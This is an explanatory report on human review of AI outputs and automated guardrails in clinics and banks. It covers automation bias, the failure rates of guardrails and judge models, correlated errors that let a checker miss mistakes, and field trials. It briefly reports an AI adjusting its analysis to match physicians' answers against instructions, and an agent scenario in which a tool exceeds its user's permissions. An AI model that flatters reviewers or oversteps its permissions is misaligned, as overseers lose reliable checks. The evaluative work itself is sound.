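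The experiment reveals little about whether a credit officer would notice a misread figure in a loan memo, because the officer would have to compare the memo with the accounts, while participants chose between two people. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the research service's own summary, recommends two measures that sound sensible but that the experiment did not test: setting clearer rules on when to override AI and giving staff data on their own decisions.

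### When adding a person lowers accuracy

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. In one example from that analysis, retold in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%.

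Most of those experiments predate generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (October 2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative systems, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations on average. In the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by an average of 0.35 standard deviations. The experiments differed so much that neither average predicts what would happen in a particular bank, and the human checks on the AI agents' work were small. Still, the same pattern appeared in an almost entirely new set of studies.

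Simple arithmetic explains how a reviewer can make a good system worse. Reviewers correct some wrong outputs, but they also spoil some right ones. Let *p* be the system's error rate, *c* the share of errors the reviewer corrects and *w* the share of correct outputs the reviewer spoils. Review reduces the number of errors only if

*c* × *p* > *w* × (1 − *p*)

The table shows what this means for a reviewer who corrects a third of errors, about the rate in the patient-message study.

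| System's error rate | Errors corrected per 1,000 outputs | Share of correct outputs the reviewer can spoil before review adds errors |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 67 | 8.3% |
| 10% | 33 | 3.7% |
| 2% | 7 | 0.7% |

As a system improves, it takes fewer unnecessary changes for human review to do more harm than good. A reviewer who was useful two years ago may therefore do net harm today, even while working in the same way.

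This count treats all errors as equal, but some are more serious than others. A doctor who makes ten sentences slightly worse but catches one wrong dose is worth having. A firm should count serious errors separately, and it could tell reviewers to correct only those. Vaccaro and colleagues found that combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. Their analysis can't show that dividing the work caused the improvement, but the finding fits the arithmetic, because a reviewer with a narrow job has fewer chances to spoil good work.

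### Attempts to improve review

**Warnings.** The most promising result comes from a second trial by the same team. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six vignettes with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on benchmark tests and a rating for each case, shown with a coloured traffic light. The researchers computed the rating by averaging the verdicts of three language models from different families. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

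Effects within that interval range from barely noticeable to very useful. The team tested both cues together, so we can't tell from the trial which one worked. The headline result is a reasoning score, but FindATrial's *Behavioral nudges to reduce doctors' overreliance on AI diagnostic suggestions*, a summary of the trial's registration, lists the main outcome as how often physicians uncritically accepted wrong recommendations. A reasoning score can rise without an equal fall in accepted errors, for instance if a green light makes doctors more willing to accept good advice.

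A bigger doubt is that the researchers planted the errors, so the three rating models had no particular reason to make the same mistakes. When ChatGPT makes an error of its own, other language models may well rate its wrong answer as correct, and the doctor then sees a green light beside a wrong diagnosis. Before relying on such a warning, a hospital should test it on errors the model actually made.

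**Judging first.** Another idea is to make reviewers commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. *AI Watchdog* (2026), which reviews earlier research, reports that such methods reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did when people made single decisions. But it cites a study of 373 people judging whether psychiatric patients would become violent, in which three such methods failed to reduce bias.

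Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tested whether 70 US physicians did better when they saw an AI's analysis before or after writing their own assessment. For those who wrote first, a customised version of GPT-4 then compared their assessment with its own. Average scores were 85% for physicians who saw the AI first and 82% for those who wrote first, against 75% for unaided work. The 3-point difference could easily be chance, but on the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher than those who wrote first.

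This is evidence against having physicians judge first to raise average scores, but not against doing so to catch errors, because the researchers planted none. They also noticed signs that the AI had adjusted its analysis to the physician's answer, despite instructions to work independently, which would make it a poor check on that answer.

Judging first also uses up the time that the tool should save. A doctor who writes a visit note before reading the scribe's draft no longer needs the draft. A bank could still use this approach on a sample of cases, by having credit officers write a short recommendation from the accounts before they open the AI's memo.

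**Explanations.** Asking the AI to justify its answer is cheaper, and the US rules on decision-support software rely on doctors being able to review the basis for a recommendation. But *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem.

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested three formats of AI advice on 101 US radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 cases. Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who had no AI. A diagnosis alone or a list of five possible diagnoses made no clear difference.

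Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians find and correct the model's errors, but their own figures on wrong advice support this only weakly. When GPT-4 was wrong, 30% of radiologists' diagnoses repeated its error if they saw its reasoning, similar to the 25% to 31% if they saw only an answer. The model was also right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step, compared with 75% when it did not. Much of the gain from step-by-step reasoning may therefore have come from better advice and radiologists' greater willingness to accept it.

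Radiologists did worst when they saw a list of possible diagnoses, adopting the model's wrong first choice 63% to 80% of the time. This is surprising because doctors use such lists to avoid settling on one diagnosis too early. Perhaps a list gives the impression that someone has already considered the alternatives.

People are less willing to admit doubt when they have AI advice. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants declined to answer 35% of the time without advice and 1% of the time with it. When money depended on the answer, the rate with advice rose only to 7%. In another experiment, money made people with AI advice more accurate because they overrode it more often. Reluctance to say "I don't know" is a problem for any firm that expects reviewers to pass uncertain cases to a specialist, since reviewers who no longer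 feel uncertain won't pass them on.

Planting errors in an AI system's output is useful for measuring reviewers as well as for research. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked the scores an AI system gave to teaching videos, after researchers had altered some of the scores. The experts caught 44% of the altered scores and objected to 10% of the correct ones. They caught 55% of the largest alterations and 29% of the smallest.

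When real errors are rare, those objections outnumber the errors caught. If 20 outputs in 1,000 were wrong, reviewers like these would catch about nine and object to 98 correct ones. If they changed everything they objected to, the output would have more errors than before.

Planting errors might also keep reviewers alert, though the evidence is indirect. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a high-quality AI read CVs less carefully, and performed worse, than recruiters whose AI was deliberately imperfect. Nobody should make a medical system worse to keep doctors alert. Mixing a few fake errors into the queue, and removing any that reviewers miss, might have a similar effect, but this would need its own trial.

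**Workload.** The number of cases a reviewer has to check in an hour may matter more than anything else on this list, but none of these trials varied it. A hospital manager therefore can't use them to judge whether 20 notes an hour is too many.

### What vignettes leave out

Errors are far more common in these experiments than in working systems. Half of the recommendations in Qazi's flawed set were wrong, as were 30% of Dratsch's test ratings and 22% of Biro's drafts. Reviewers who see that many errors are often reminded to stay alert. In daily work they may see errors in 2% of outputs or less, and AHRQ warns that clinicians may become less vigilant when AI is rarely wrong. This problem is probably growing, because newer models make fewer errors than the GPT-4 versions used in most of these trials.

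Experiments also give people more time than they have at work. The physicians in Qazi's study had more than 12 minutes for each case, while the physicians at UC Davis took a median of 38 seconds to rate a draft. For both reasons, reviewers at work may catch fewer errors than volunteers do.

In other ways, reviewers at work have advantages over those in experiments. A working doctor can question the patient, order a test or ask a colleague, and faces the consequences of a mistake. Someone who has used a tool for months may also have learned where it tends to fail. According to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, most randomised studies of diagnostic language models have used fixed written cases or structured tasks, which allow none of this.

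One trial in real clinics found less deference than the vignettes suggest. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes written by physicians with and without help from a chatbot called PreA. A classification program could hardly tell the two sets apart, so the physicians were evidently not copying the chatbot's assessments wholesale. But this method would miss a physician who accepts a dangerous error in one case out of 100 and thinks independently in the rest.

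Vignette experiments can therefore show that competent people follow wrong advice, and can compare ways of presenting advice. A firm can't use them to estimate its own catch rate, because that depends on its AI system's errors, its staff and their workload.

### Is human review only symbolic?

Abulibdeh and colleagues argued in *The Lancet* in June 2026 that human review in healthcare reassures people more than it protects them. Their article, *Who's really in the loop?*, is a viewpoint rather than a new study. In a summary for a global health-information network, Pakenham-Walsh (2026) calls their case compelling and quotes their claim that review "often collapses into superficial reviews and cursory approvals".

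Abulibdeh and colleagues give three reasons why having clinicians review AI output may not prevent harm. First, AI can spread existing inequalities much faster than individual clinicians can correct them. Second, some harms fall on people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once, and a lone reviewer who is supposed to be neutral may not see the pattern. Third, clinicians often lack the time and resources to question the output, especially in poorer countries where each one cares for very many patients. The clinician then takes the blame for a failure that the institution made likely. Abulibdeh and colleagues propose giving communities the power to suspend harmful systems and moving liability from clinicians to the organisations that build and deploy the tools.

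The experiments partly support the third reason. If doctors with 12 minutes and recent training still follow wrong advice, doctors with less time will probably not do better. The first two reasons concern patterns across many patients, which even a careful reviewer cannot see by looking at one case at a time, so monitoring is needed to find them.

Human review that catches a third of errors still seems more than symbolic. In the patient-message study, five of the 20 physicians spotted the child's ketoacidosis, and without review every one of those replies would have gone out. When GPT-4 was wrong, about 70% of the radiologists who saw a bare diagnosis or step-by-step reasoning did not adopt its answer. People and AI also tend to fail on different cases, which may be why *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) found mixed groups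 the most accurate. A reviewer can also know things that are not in the file, such as that the patient sounded breathless on the phone.

The case for moving liability to institutions holds even if human review catches some errors. A hospital that had to pay for missed errors would have a reason to measure how many its reviewers miss, and to give them more time if they miss too many. Until it has measured this, the hospital would be prudent to assume that reviewers catch no more than a third to a half of serious errors, and to decide on that basis which systems it can safely run. It can probably help reviewers catch more by giving them a specific task, such as checking every drug and dose against the recording, instead of asking them to approve the whole note.

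## Bench tests of guardrails

Because reviewers miss so many errors, banks and hospitals also run automated checks on AI outputs before reviewers see them. Researchers test these guardrails on fixed sets of examples with known errors. They measure the *detection rate*, which is the share of errors the guardrail flags, and the *false-alarm rate*, which is the share of sound outputs it flags. Some researchers instead report *precision*, the share of flags that are right, which falls as errors become rarer. Guardrails are best at checking a stated figure or name against its source and much worse at detecting omissions.

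Two invented drafts show what each type can catch. A bank's assistant writes a credit memo on a company with $21 million of debt and $6 million of annual earnings. The memo gives the ratio of debt to earnings as 3.0 instead of 3.5, takes the sales figure from the wrong year's accounts, and omits a clause that lets another lender demand early repayment. A hospital's assistant writes instructions for an arthritis patient. The doctor prescribed 10 mg of methotrexate once a week and told the patient to stop taking ibuprofen. The draft gives the dose as 15 mg once a week and doesn't mention ibuprofen.

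### Limits on permitted questions

The first guardrail is a classifier, often a small language model, that checks the user's request against a list of forbidden or permitted topics before the main model writes anything. It blocks requests on topics that are forbidden or not permitted. It would rightly allow both requests, so it would not prevent any of the five errors, but it would block a loan officer's request to the credit assistant for a share tip.

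Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services*, tested four general-purpose guardrails at Bloomberg: two versions of Llama Guard, AEGIS and ShieldGemma. The 10,400 test requests came from events where staff tried to make financial question-answering systems misbehave. Annotators judged 5,898 of them unsafe for reasons such as investment advice or market manipulation. With default settings, the guardrails caught 7% to 22% of the unsafe requests and 1% to 12% of the unsafe answers. They blocked at most 0.5% of 649 ordinary business questions.

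The researchers then added the financial categories to each guardrail's instructions. ShieldGemma's detection rate on requests rose from 10% to 35%, but it now blocked 32.8% of the ordinary questions. Gehrmann and colleagues suspect that each guardrail's training had limited it to its developers' list of topics. These models are old now, and a bank could train a guardrail on its own rules, but a filter for hate speech and violence may not recognise insider trading.

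Checking whether a request is on topic looks easier. *GAF-Guard* (Tirupathi, Salwala and colleagues, 2025), a paper from a team at IBM, reports that a small language model accepted every request when simply asked whether each was relevant. With a scoring guide, a model-based check classified 86% of requests correctly. The team used artificially generated requests about software development, so the 86% figure is weak evidence of how well such a check would work in a bank or a clinic.

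### Answers restricted to approved documents

The next guardrail has the system search an approved collection of documents, pass the relevant extracts to the model and tell it to answer only from those. For the memo, the collection would be the borrower's accounts and loan contracts. For the medication instruction, it would be the prescription and the drug's package insert.

*Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* (2026) tested one system on 213 prescriptions, with and without package inserts. Hallucinations affected 42 prescriptions without the inserts and 10 with them. Eight of those 10 involved errors about drug interactions, mostly for patients taking several other drugs. Each insert covers one drug, so the model may still have given unsupported answers about several drugs together.

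Restricting the sources doesn't stop a model from misusing them. Last year's accounts are an approved document, so this guardrail would pass the wrong sales figure. *Confident but unsupported* (2026), an audit of language models in drug safety, points out that an answer can cite valid records and still overstate what they show. *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) reports that, on a benchmark built from US company filings, models get worse at spotting hallucinations as the extracts get longer. A bank would probably do better to supply the relevant pages than the whole annual report.

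### Checking each claim against its source

A claim checker works on the finished draft. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *FinGround*, describe one for financial answers:

1. It splits the answer into single claims and sorts them by type, such as a quoted number, a date or a calculated figure.
2. It finds the passage or table cell that bears on each claim.
3. It marks the claim as supported, contradicted or unverifiable. For a calculated figure, it picks one of 47 formulas, takes the inputs from the tables and redoes the sum, allowing 0.5% for rounding.

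This would catch the memo's ratio, because $21 million divided by $6 million is 3.5. It might also catch the sales figure, since it compares the period as well as the amount, but only if the memo gives the year for that figure. It would catch the 15 mg dose if it used the prescription as its source. It would miss both omissions, because there is no claim to check.

The checker found 90.2% of the unsupported claims in 1,200 answers written by GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, both old models, and 92.7% of its flags were right. It found only 71.4% of wrong numbers that were within 5% of the true value. That is worrying for a bank, because a reader is also unlikely to notice a figure that is nearly right. About half of the false alarms came from hedged wording such as "approximately", and another 31% came from figures that companies had later restated.

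The precision would be much lower on a memo with few errors. Guo and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 6.1%. At that rate, if 1.5% of claims are wrong, three 50-claim memos would get about nine false flags and two real ones. Letting the system rewrite what it flags is also risky, because 4.1% of the rewritten claims contained a new error. For a credit memo, it seems safer to show the officer the flag and the table cell.

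### Fixed rules

Some checks need no language model. A rule can compare a dose with the normal range for the drug, recompute a ratio or reconcile a total to the ledger. Rules are easy to test because the same input always gives the same result. But a rule catches only the errors its author thought of. A range check would block 15 mg of methotrexate every day, which could kill the patient. It would pass 15 mg once a week even if that were the wrong dose for this patient, because it is a normal dose for others.

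The best-known tests in medicine come from *pharmacovigilance*, the monitoring of side effects after a drug goes on sale. Research there is sparse, and *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance*, a 2026 review, put only six studies in its group on guardrails and other support systems. One of the six, *The Need for Guardrails with Large Language Models in Medical Safety-Critical Settings* (Hakim, Painter and colleagues, 2024), tested a small model that translated Japanese side-effect reports into English for the drugmaker GSK. Reviewers found drug-name errors in 59% of 210 translations, but that rate describes an older generation of models.

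The main guardrail used a dictionary of drug names to flag any that appeared in only the original or only the translation. In a random sample of 20 cases, it caught every invented drug name. Even if all 20 had contained one, that would only support the claim that the rule misses fewer than about 14% of invented names. The rule missed some misspelt names when the correct spelling also appeared in the text. A similar rule for side effects found many mismatches even in the human translations, because people describe symptoms in ordinary words that the dictionary lacks.

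Wu, Nagori and Kamaleswaran (2026), in *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk*, tested five newer models behind five sets of fixed rules, which cover an answer's format, completeness and consistency, the model's authority to give it and its use of tools. When the system could withhold a failed answer and pass the case to a clinician, at most 6% of what users saw broke a rule, whichever model wrote it. Without a clinician to take over, the rate ranged from zero to 50%. The weakest model, Qwen 7B, stayed within 6% only because the system withheld more than half of its answers. Over 99% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers went straight to the user.

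On 2,935 scenarios from three hospital sites, the rules and the handoff cut violations by the model Llama 3.1 70B from 24.9% to zero. The most useful part of the study is a small check of whether the answers that passed were safe. An emergency physician read 30 of them and rated five as potentially harmful, two of them catastrophically so. The errors included a misread laboratory result and a missed neurological emergency, which no rule covered. The estimated rate of potentially harmful answers is rough because it rests on one physician and 30 answers (95% confidence interval 7% to 34%), but it is well above zero.

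### A second model as judge

A judge is a language model that reads the source and the draft and flags anything in the draft that the source doesn't support. It can catch errors that no rule anticipates. If the credit memo described falling sales as "stable", a judge could flag the word, but a rule that matches figures would miss it because there is no figure to compare.

*Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* (2026) used the model Llama 4 to filter the output of a medical agent that invented patient statements and test results. The filter blocked 532 of 728 hallucinations (73%). The 196 it missed affected the diagnosis in 70% of the scenarios, because the agent produced more than three hallucinations per case. An improved agent produced 461 hallucinations, and the filter missed 94. Fewer hallucinations by the agent, rather than better filtering,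 accounted for most of the drop in missed hallucinations.

A judge model can miss an error because it would have made the same one. Suppose a borrower's accounts put the older year in the first column, where most companies put the latest. A model trained on thousands of ordinary accounts may take a figure from the wrong column, and a judge trained on much the same accounts may read the same column and confirm the figure.

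*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models give the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions. When two of the 71 models on one leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong answers would give 33%. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

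Suppose a judge model answers each question itself and flags any draft whose answer differs from its own. If it is wrong on half of the questions the first model got wrong, and the two give the same answer in 60% of the cases where both are wrong, the judge misses 30% of the first model's errors. If its wrong answers were random, it would miss 17%.

Buying the judge from another company helps only modestly. Kim and colleagues found that sharing a developer raised models' agreement on wrong answers by only two to seven percentage points. More accurate models shared more errors, even across companies, so the problem may grow as models improve. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar pattern in forecasts of 568 events. The errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

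These studies tested models on exam questions and forecasts, and two models may differ more when they read a loan file. Flaws in a test can also inflate the measured agreement. They accounted for some of the agreement in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), where all 37 models failed the same 160 of more than 12,000 questions.

### Why omissions are harder to catch

Omissions are often more common than hallucinations. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), clinicians annotated 12,999 sentences from clinical notes that AI wrote in 18 set-ups. The paper reports a hallucination rate of 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45%. According to the study's preprint, the researchers worked at Tortus AI, which makes an AI scribe. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites a study with a larger gap, in which clinicians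 reviewed 147 AI summaries of patient charts and flagged 46 omissions and five hallucinations.

To find omissions in a draft summary, the checker has to start from the source and decide which facts matter, because checking each sentence of the draft won't reveal what is missing. For a long hospital stay, the source may contain hundreds of sentences, most of which don't belong in the summary.

In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested eight versions of an LLM judge, all using the same GPT-family model. They built 500 pairs of clinical notes, identical except that one note in each pair had a fact removed, added or altered. When a fact had been added or altered, the judges scored the flawed note lower than the other 79% to 94% of the time. When a fact had been removed, they did so only 50% to 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

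A hospital has no matching note for comparison, so it needs a judge that can flag a single note. Rewording the instructions or asking the judge eight times didn't help much. Detection improved when the judge first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note.

| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Sound notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Judge gives one yes/no verdict on accuracy and completeness | 40.3% | 31.8% |
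| Judge scores the note eight times | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Lists the facts, then checks them all in one step | 36.9% | 6.2% |
| Lists the facts, then checks each separately | 24.6% | 2.7% |

The last two methods look for omissions by checking a draft against a list of facts. One item on the list would be "the doctor told the patient to stop ibuprofen", and the system would search the draft instruction for it. The bank could do the same with every condition in the borrower's loan contracts. Even so, the better method missed 63% of the flawed notes, and the researchers set the flagging rules for these two methods after seeing the results. Both methods failed when the omitted fact still appeared elsewhere in the note. If the memo's summary mentioned the repayment clause but the section on loan terms left it out, the check would probably pass.

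Deciding which facts matter is a separate problem. Lin and colleagues, at Stanford, trained a model on 5,000 past hospital admissions to predict which sentences from a patient's notes doctors would include in their summary. For a new patient, the system picks the 100 sentences most likely to be included, and a language model checks whether the AI summary covers each one. The researchers tested it on 25 summaries written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. On average, at least one of two clinicians confirmed 5.6 of the top ten flags per summary, compared with 3.3 when a language model judged importance instead.

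The clinicians reviewed only flagged sentences, so the detection rate is unknown. The system also learns from what doctors have written, so it will tend to miss anything they habitually leave out. But at 3 to 13 cents per summary, it is cheap enough to use for every patient.

Human reviewers may not share this weakness. Fox and colleagues point out that the physicians in Biro's patient-message experiment caught omissions about as often as other errors, though the experiment had only four flawed drafts. If the pattern holds, a hospital could rely mainly on guardrails to catch false statements and ask its reviewers to focus on omissions.

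### Abstention and the layered design HALO

Any of these checks can supply the score that decides when the system abstains, but this works only if bad drafts score lower than good ones, and they may not. Hakim and colleagues measured their model's uncertainty about each word and found that it was higher in the translations reviewers judged accurate. A threshold on that uncertainty would have sent the better translations to a person and released the worse ones.

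HALO, the six-layer design that Răduță and colleagues published in July 2026, combines most of the guardrails described so far. They tested only part of it, using a small public version rather than their company's product.

| Layer | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Answers drawn from approved documents | Proposed only |
| Fixed workflow with limits on tool use | Proposed only |
| Verification by source matching and a judge | Measured |
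| Abstention when the score is low | Simulated on the same test answers |
| A log of every step | Proposed only |
| Monitoring and automatic repair | Proposed only |

An insurance company in the paper cuts its hallucination rate from 28% to 8%, but the company and its figures are invented.

The source matcher scores each extracted value by adding four weights: 0.30 if the exact value appears in the source, 0.40 if it appears beside the expected label, and 0.15 each for a valid format and a plausible size. In the medication instruction, 15 mg has a valid format and a plausible size but isn't in the prescription, so it scores 0.30 and goes to a pharmacist. The memo's sales figure scores 1.00 because it appears in the old accounts beside the word "Sales".

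The test used 2,700 answers from older models, 35% of which contained a hallucination. The matcher caught 84% of the flawed answers but, judging by the published precision, also flagged about 64% of the sound ones. It worked best on text written from structured records, where it caught 95% of flawed answers and about a third of its flags were false. On summaries, it caught 48% of flawed answers, and about three quarters of its flags were false.

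Given a random pair of answers, one flawed and one sound, the two judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini, each ranked them correctly about 84% to 85% of the time, compared with 64% for the matcher. Averaging the matcher's score with a judge's did not improve this result. A firm planning to use both judges would need to know whether they missed the same answers, which their similar results don't show.

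Abstention helped less than the design suggests. When the matcher withheld the lowest-scoring half of the answers, the share of released answers without a hallucination rose from 65% to 76%. If the scores had perfectly separated flawed answers from sound ones, withholding 14% would have achieved the same result. Răduță and colleagues deserve credit for publishing such modest results about their own idea, but the results do not support the "zero hallucination" in their title.

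### Limits on what an agent may do

If the assistants could take actions, the bank's might email the borrower and the hospital's might send the instruction to the patient's phone. *AGL-1* (Sure, 2026) sets out the usual limits for such agents: permissions for each tool, caps on transactions, human approval before certain steps, and a way to undo what the agent has done. In one scenario, an agent looks up an outdated policy and then uses a tool with wider permissions than the employee it works for has. The paper is a proposal and contains no measurements.

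Unlike the other guardrails, permissions work without detecting errors. An assistant that can't send messages won't send a wrong one, even if it drafts one. The bank still has to test that the block works and that the assistant can't send messages another way, such as through a shared mailbox. Permissions can't help with actions the assistant has to take, so the bank needs to detect when those are wrong.

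*Spectral Guardrails for Agents in the Wild* (2026) tried to catch wrong tool calls by analysing patterns inside the model as it chose a tool. On 1,000 finance tasks, the small model Llama 3.1 8B made 613 wrong tool calls, and the better detectors caught 77% to 79% of them. Between 17% and 23% of their flags were false, so they flagged at least a quarter of the correct calls. The method also needs access to the model's internals, which a bank renting a model from a vendor usually doesn't have.

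### From test sets to real errors

Planted errors are often cleaner than real ones. When Fox and colleagues tried to remove every trace of a fact from a realistic note, 44% of the attempts failed, mostly because the fact still appeared somewhere or the note no longer read naturally. The omissions left in that part of the test set are therefore cleaner than those a scribe produces. None of the thresholds they set on the planted errors transferred to notes from commercial scribes. After they reset the threshold, the one-step fact check still beat the best ordinary judge, with half as many false alarms.

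The reference answers can also be wrong. Many tests treat a clinician's note as the truth, so an error in the note can cause a guardrail's correct output to be scored as a mistake. Fox and colleagues compared 98 such notes from two public collections with their transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in every note, with averages of about 7 per note in one collection and 11 in the other.

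A guardrail's score also depends on who chose the test examples. Llama Guard 3's developers reported a score of 0.94 on their own test, using a measure that combines detection with precision and has a maximum of 1. It scored 0.34 on the closest category in the Bloomberg data. The medical literature has few such outside checks. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* (2026) cites a review of 30 studies of AI medical summaries, and only two of those studies tested the system on data from elsewhere. Reported hallucination rates in that literature range from 1.47% to 61.6%.

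Vendors ran much of the research described here. Fox's team works for a company that sells evaluation tools, and HALO's designers work for the company that sells it. Their results may still be right, and several are unflattering to the sellers, but a buyer should ask for a test on cases the vendor hasn't seen. A few hundred of the buyer's own past drafts would be enough, if staff have checked them against the source for omissions and false statements. The buyer would then know roughly what the guardrail catches in its own documents, but it would need a live trial to learn whether staff act on the flags.

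## Trials in working clinics and banks

Trials with real patients and customers can show whether staff act on an AI system's warnings and whether anyone benefits. The clearest success was in Swedish breast screening, where software decided how many radiologists should read each scan. In Kenyan clinics, software that checked clinicians' work improved their notes but had no clear effect on patients' health, and staff fully followed only a fifth of its most serious warnings. At a German bank, customers were more willing to follow advice when a banker was involved, even though the banker did not make it more accurate.

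### Software that decides how many people look

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether software could pick out the scans that need both. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, January 2026) reports the final results. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening or screening with AI. In the AI group, the software sent each scan to one or two radiologists, depending on how suspicious it looked, and helped them spot possible cancers. It never cleared a woman without a radiologist reading her scan.

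In earlier results from the trial, radiologists had 44% less reading to do and found 29% more cancers, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026). But some tumours grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm, so finding more cancers isn't necessarily a benefit. A better test is the number of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose between screenings or within two years of the last one. These include cancers that both the radiologists and the software missed.

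There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening was no more than 20% worse, and it narrowly did, since the upper end of the confidence interval was 18% worse. The trial doesn't establish any reduction, although the cancer news site ecancer reported that AI reduces later diagnoses by 12%.

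Screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The false alarm rate was the same in both groups. With the group sizes given in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, these percentages imply that radiologists found about 340 cancers with AI and 260 without, while about 82 and 93 appeared in the following two years. So screening with AI found roughly 75 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared later. Many of the other extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, when they might have been harder to treat, and some might never have caused harm. Fewer of the cancers that appeared between screenings were large (38 with AI, 48 without), which is encouraging, but these numbers are small.

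In the laboratory test on British screening staff, readers found far fewer of the cancers that the AI had failed to flag. This may also have happened in Sweden, but if so, the gains on other scans outweighed it. The Swedish design also limits the harm from sorting mistakes. If the software wrongly rates a scan as low risk, one radiologist still reads it, instead of two. A hospital where only one radiologist reads each scan could save work this way only by letting the software clear some women alone, which MASAI did not test.

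### Software that checks the clinician

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, staffed by clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma in clinical medicine. Its AI Consult tool uses OpenAI's GPT-4o inside the electronic record. The tool automatically comments on what the officer types and shows a red alert for anything in the record it flags as wrong or potentially harmful. The officer can ignore its comments. Michigan Public (2026) describes an officer who credits the tool with a referral that led to the diagnosis of an infant's heart defect. She says she would otherwise have missed the defect.

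*AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), an early study of about 40,000 visits, estimated that the tool would prevent diagnostic errors in 22,000 of Penda's visits a year and treatment errors in 29,000. OpenAI, which makes the underlying model, was a partner in the study.

A randomised trial then tested whether patients did better with the tool. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) assigned 103 clinical officers in 16 clinics to work with or without it and enrolled 9,691 patients. They randomised officers instead of patients because an officer who had read the tool's advice on one patient might apply it to the next.

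Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose officer had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (95% confidence interval 45% lower to 8% higher). Because the direction of the result depends on the adjustment, it is weak evidence of benefit or harm. Agweyu and colleagues give a plausible range of 13 fewer failures to one more per 1,000 patients. They conclude that a large benefit is unlikely and that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in rare outcomes such as death.

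Experts who reviewed the written records of 2,000 visits were clearly more likely to rate the diagnosis and treatment plan as appropriate if the officer had used the tool. But the tool comments on those same records as the officer types, so some of the improvement may reflect better notes rather than better care. The same doubt probably applies to the error reductions in the earlier study.

The trial's results on red alerts are the most useful for designing guardrails. Experts reviewed 1,000 of these alerts and rated 92% as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The table shows what the officers did.

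| Officer's response to a red alert | Share of 1,000 alerts |
|---|---|
| Followed the advice fully | 19.5% |
| Followed part of it | 57.3% |
| Did not follow it | 23.2% |

The experts thought the officer's response was unjustified in 716 of the 1,000 cases. Officers fully followed only 195 alerts, so in at least 521 of the unjustified responses, the officer followed only part of the advice or none of it.

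The officers in the Penda trial seem to have trusted AI too little, unlike the doctors in most of the laboratory experiments, who trusted it too much. Or they may have agreed with the advice but lacked the time to act on it, since the median consultation lasted 11 minutes. Either way, making the alerts more accurate would help Penda little until officers act on more of them. The trial let officers respond to alerts as they liked. A clinic could instead require a short written reason for overriding a red alert, or send the case to a senior colleague, though someone would have to test whether that helps or just annoys people.

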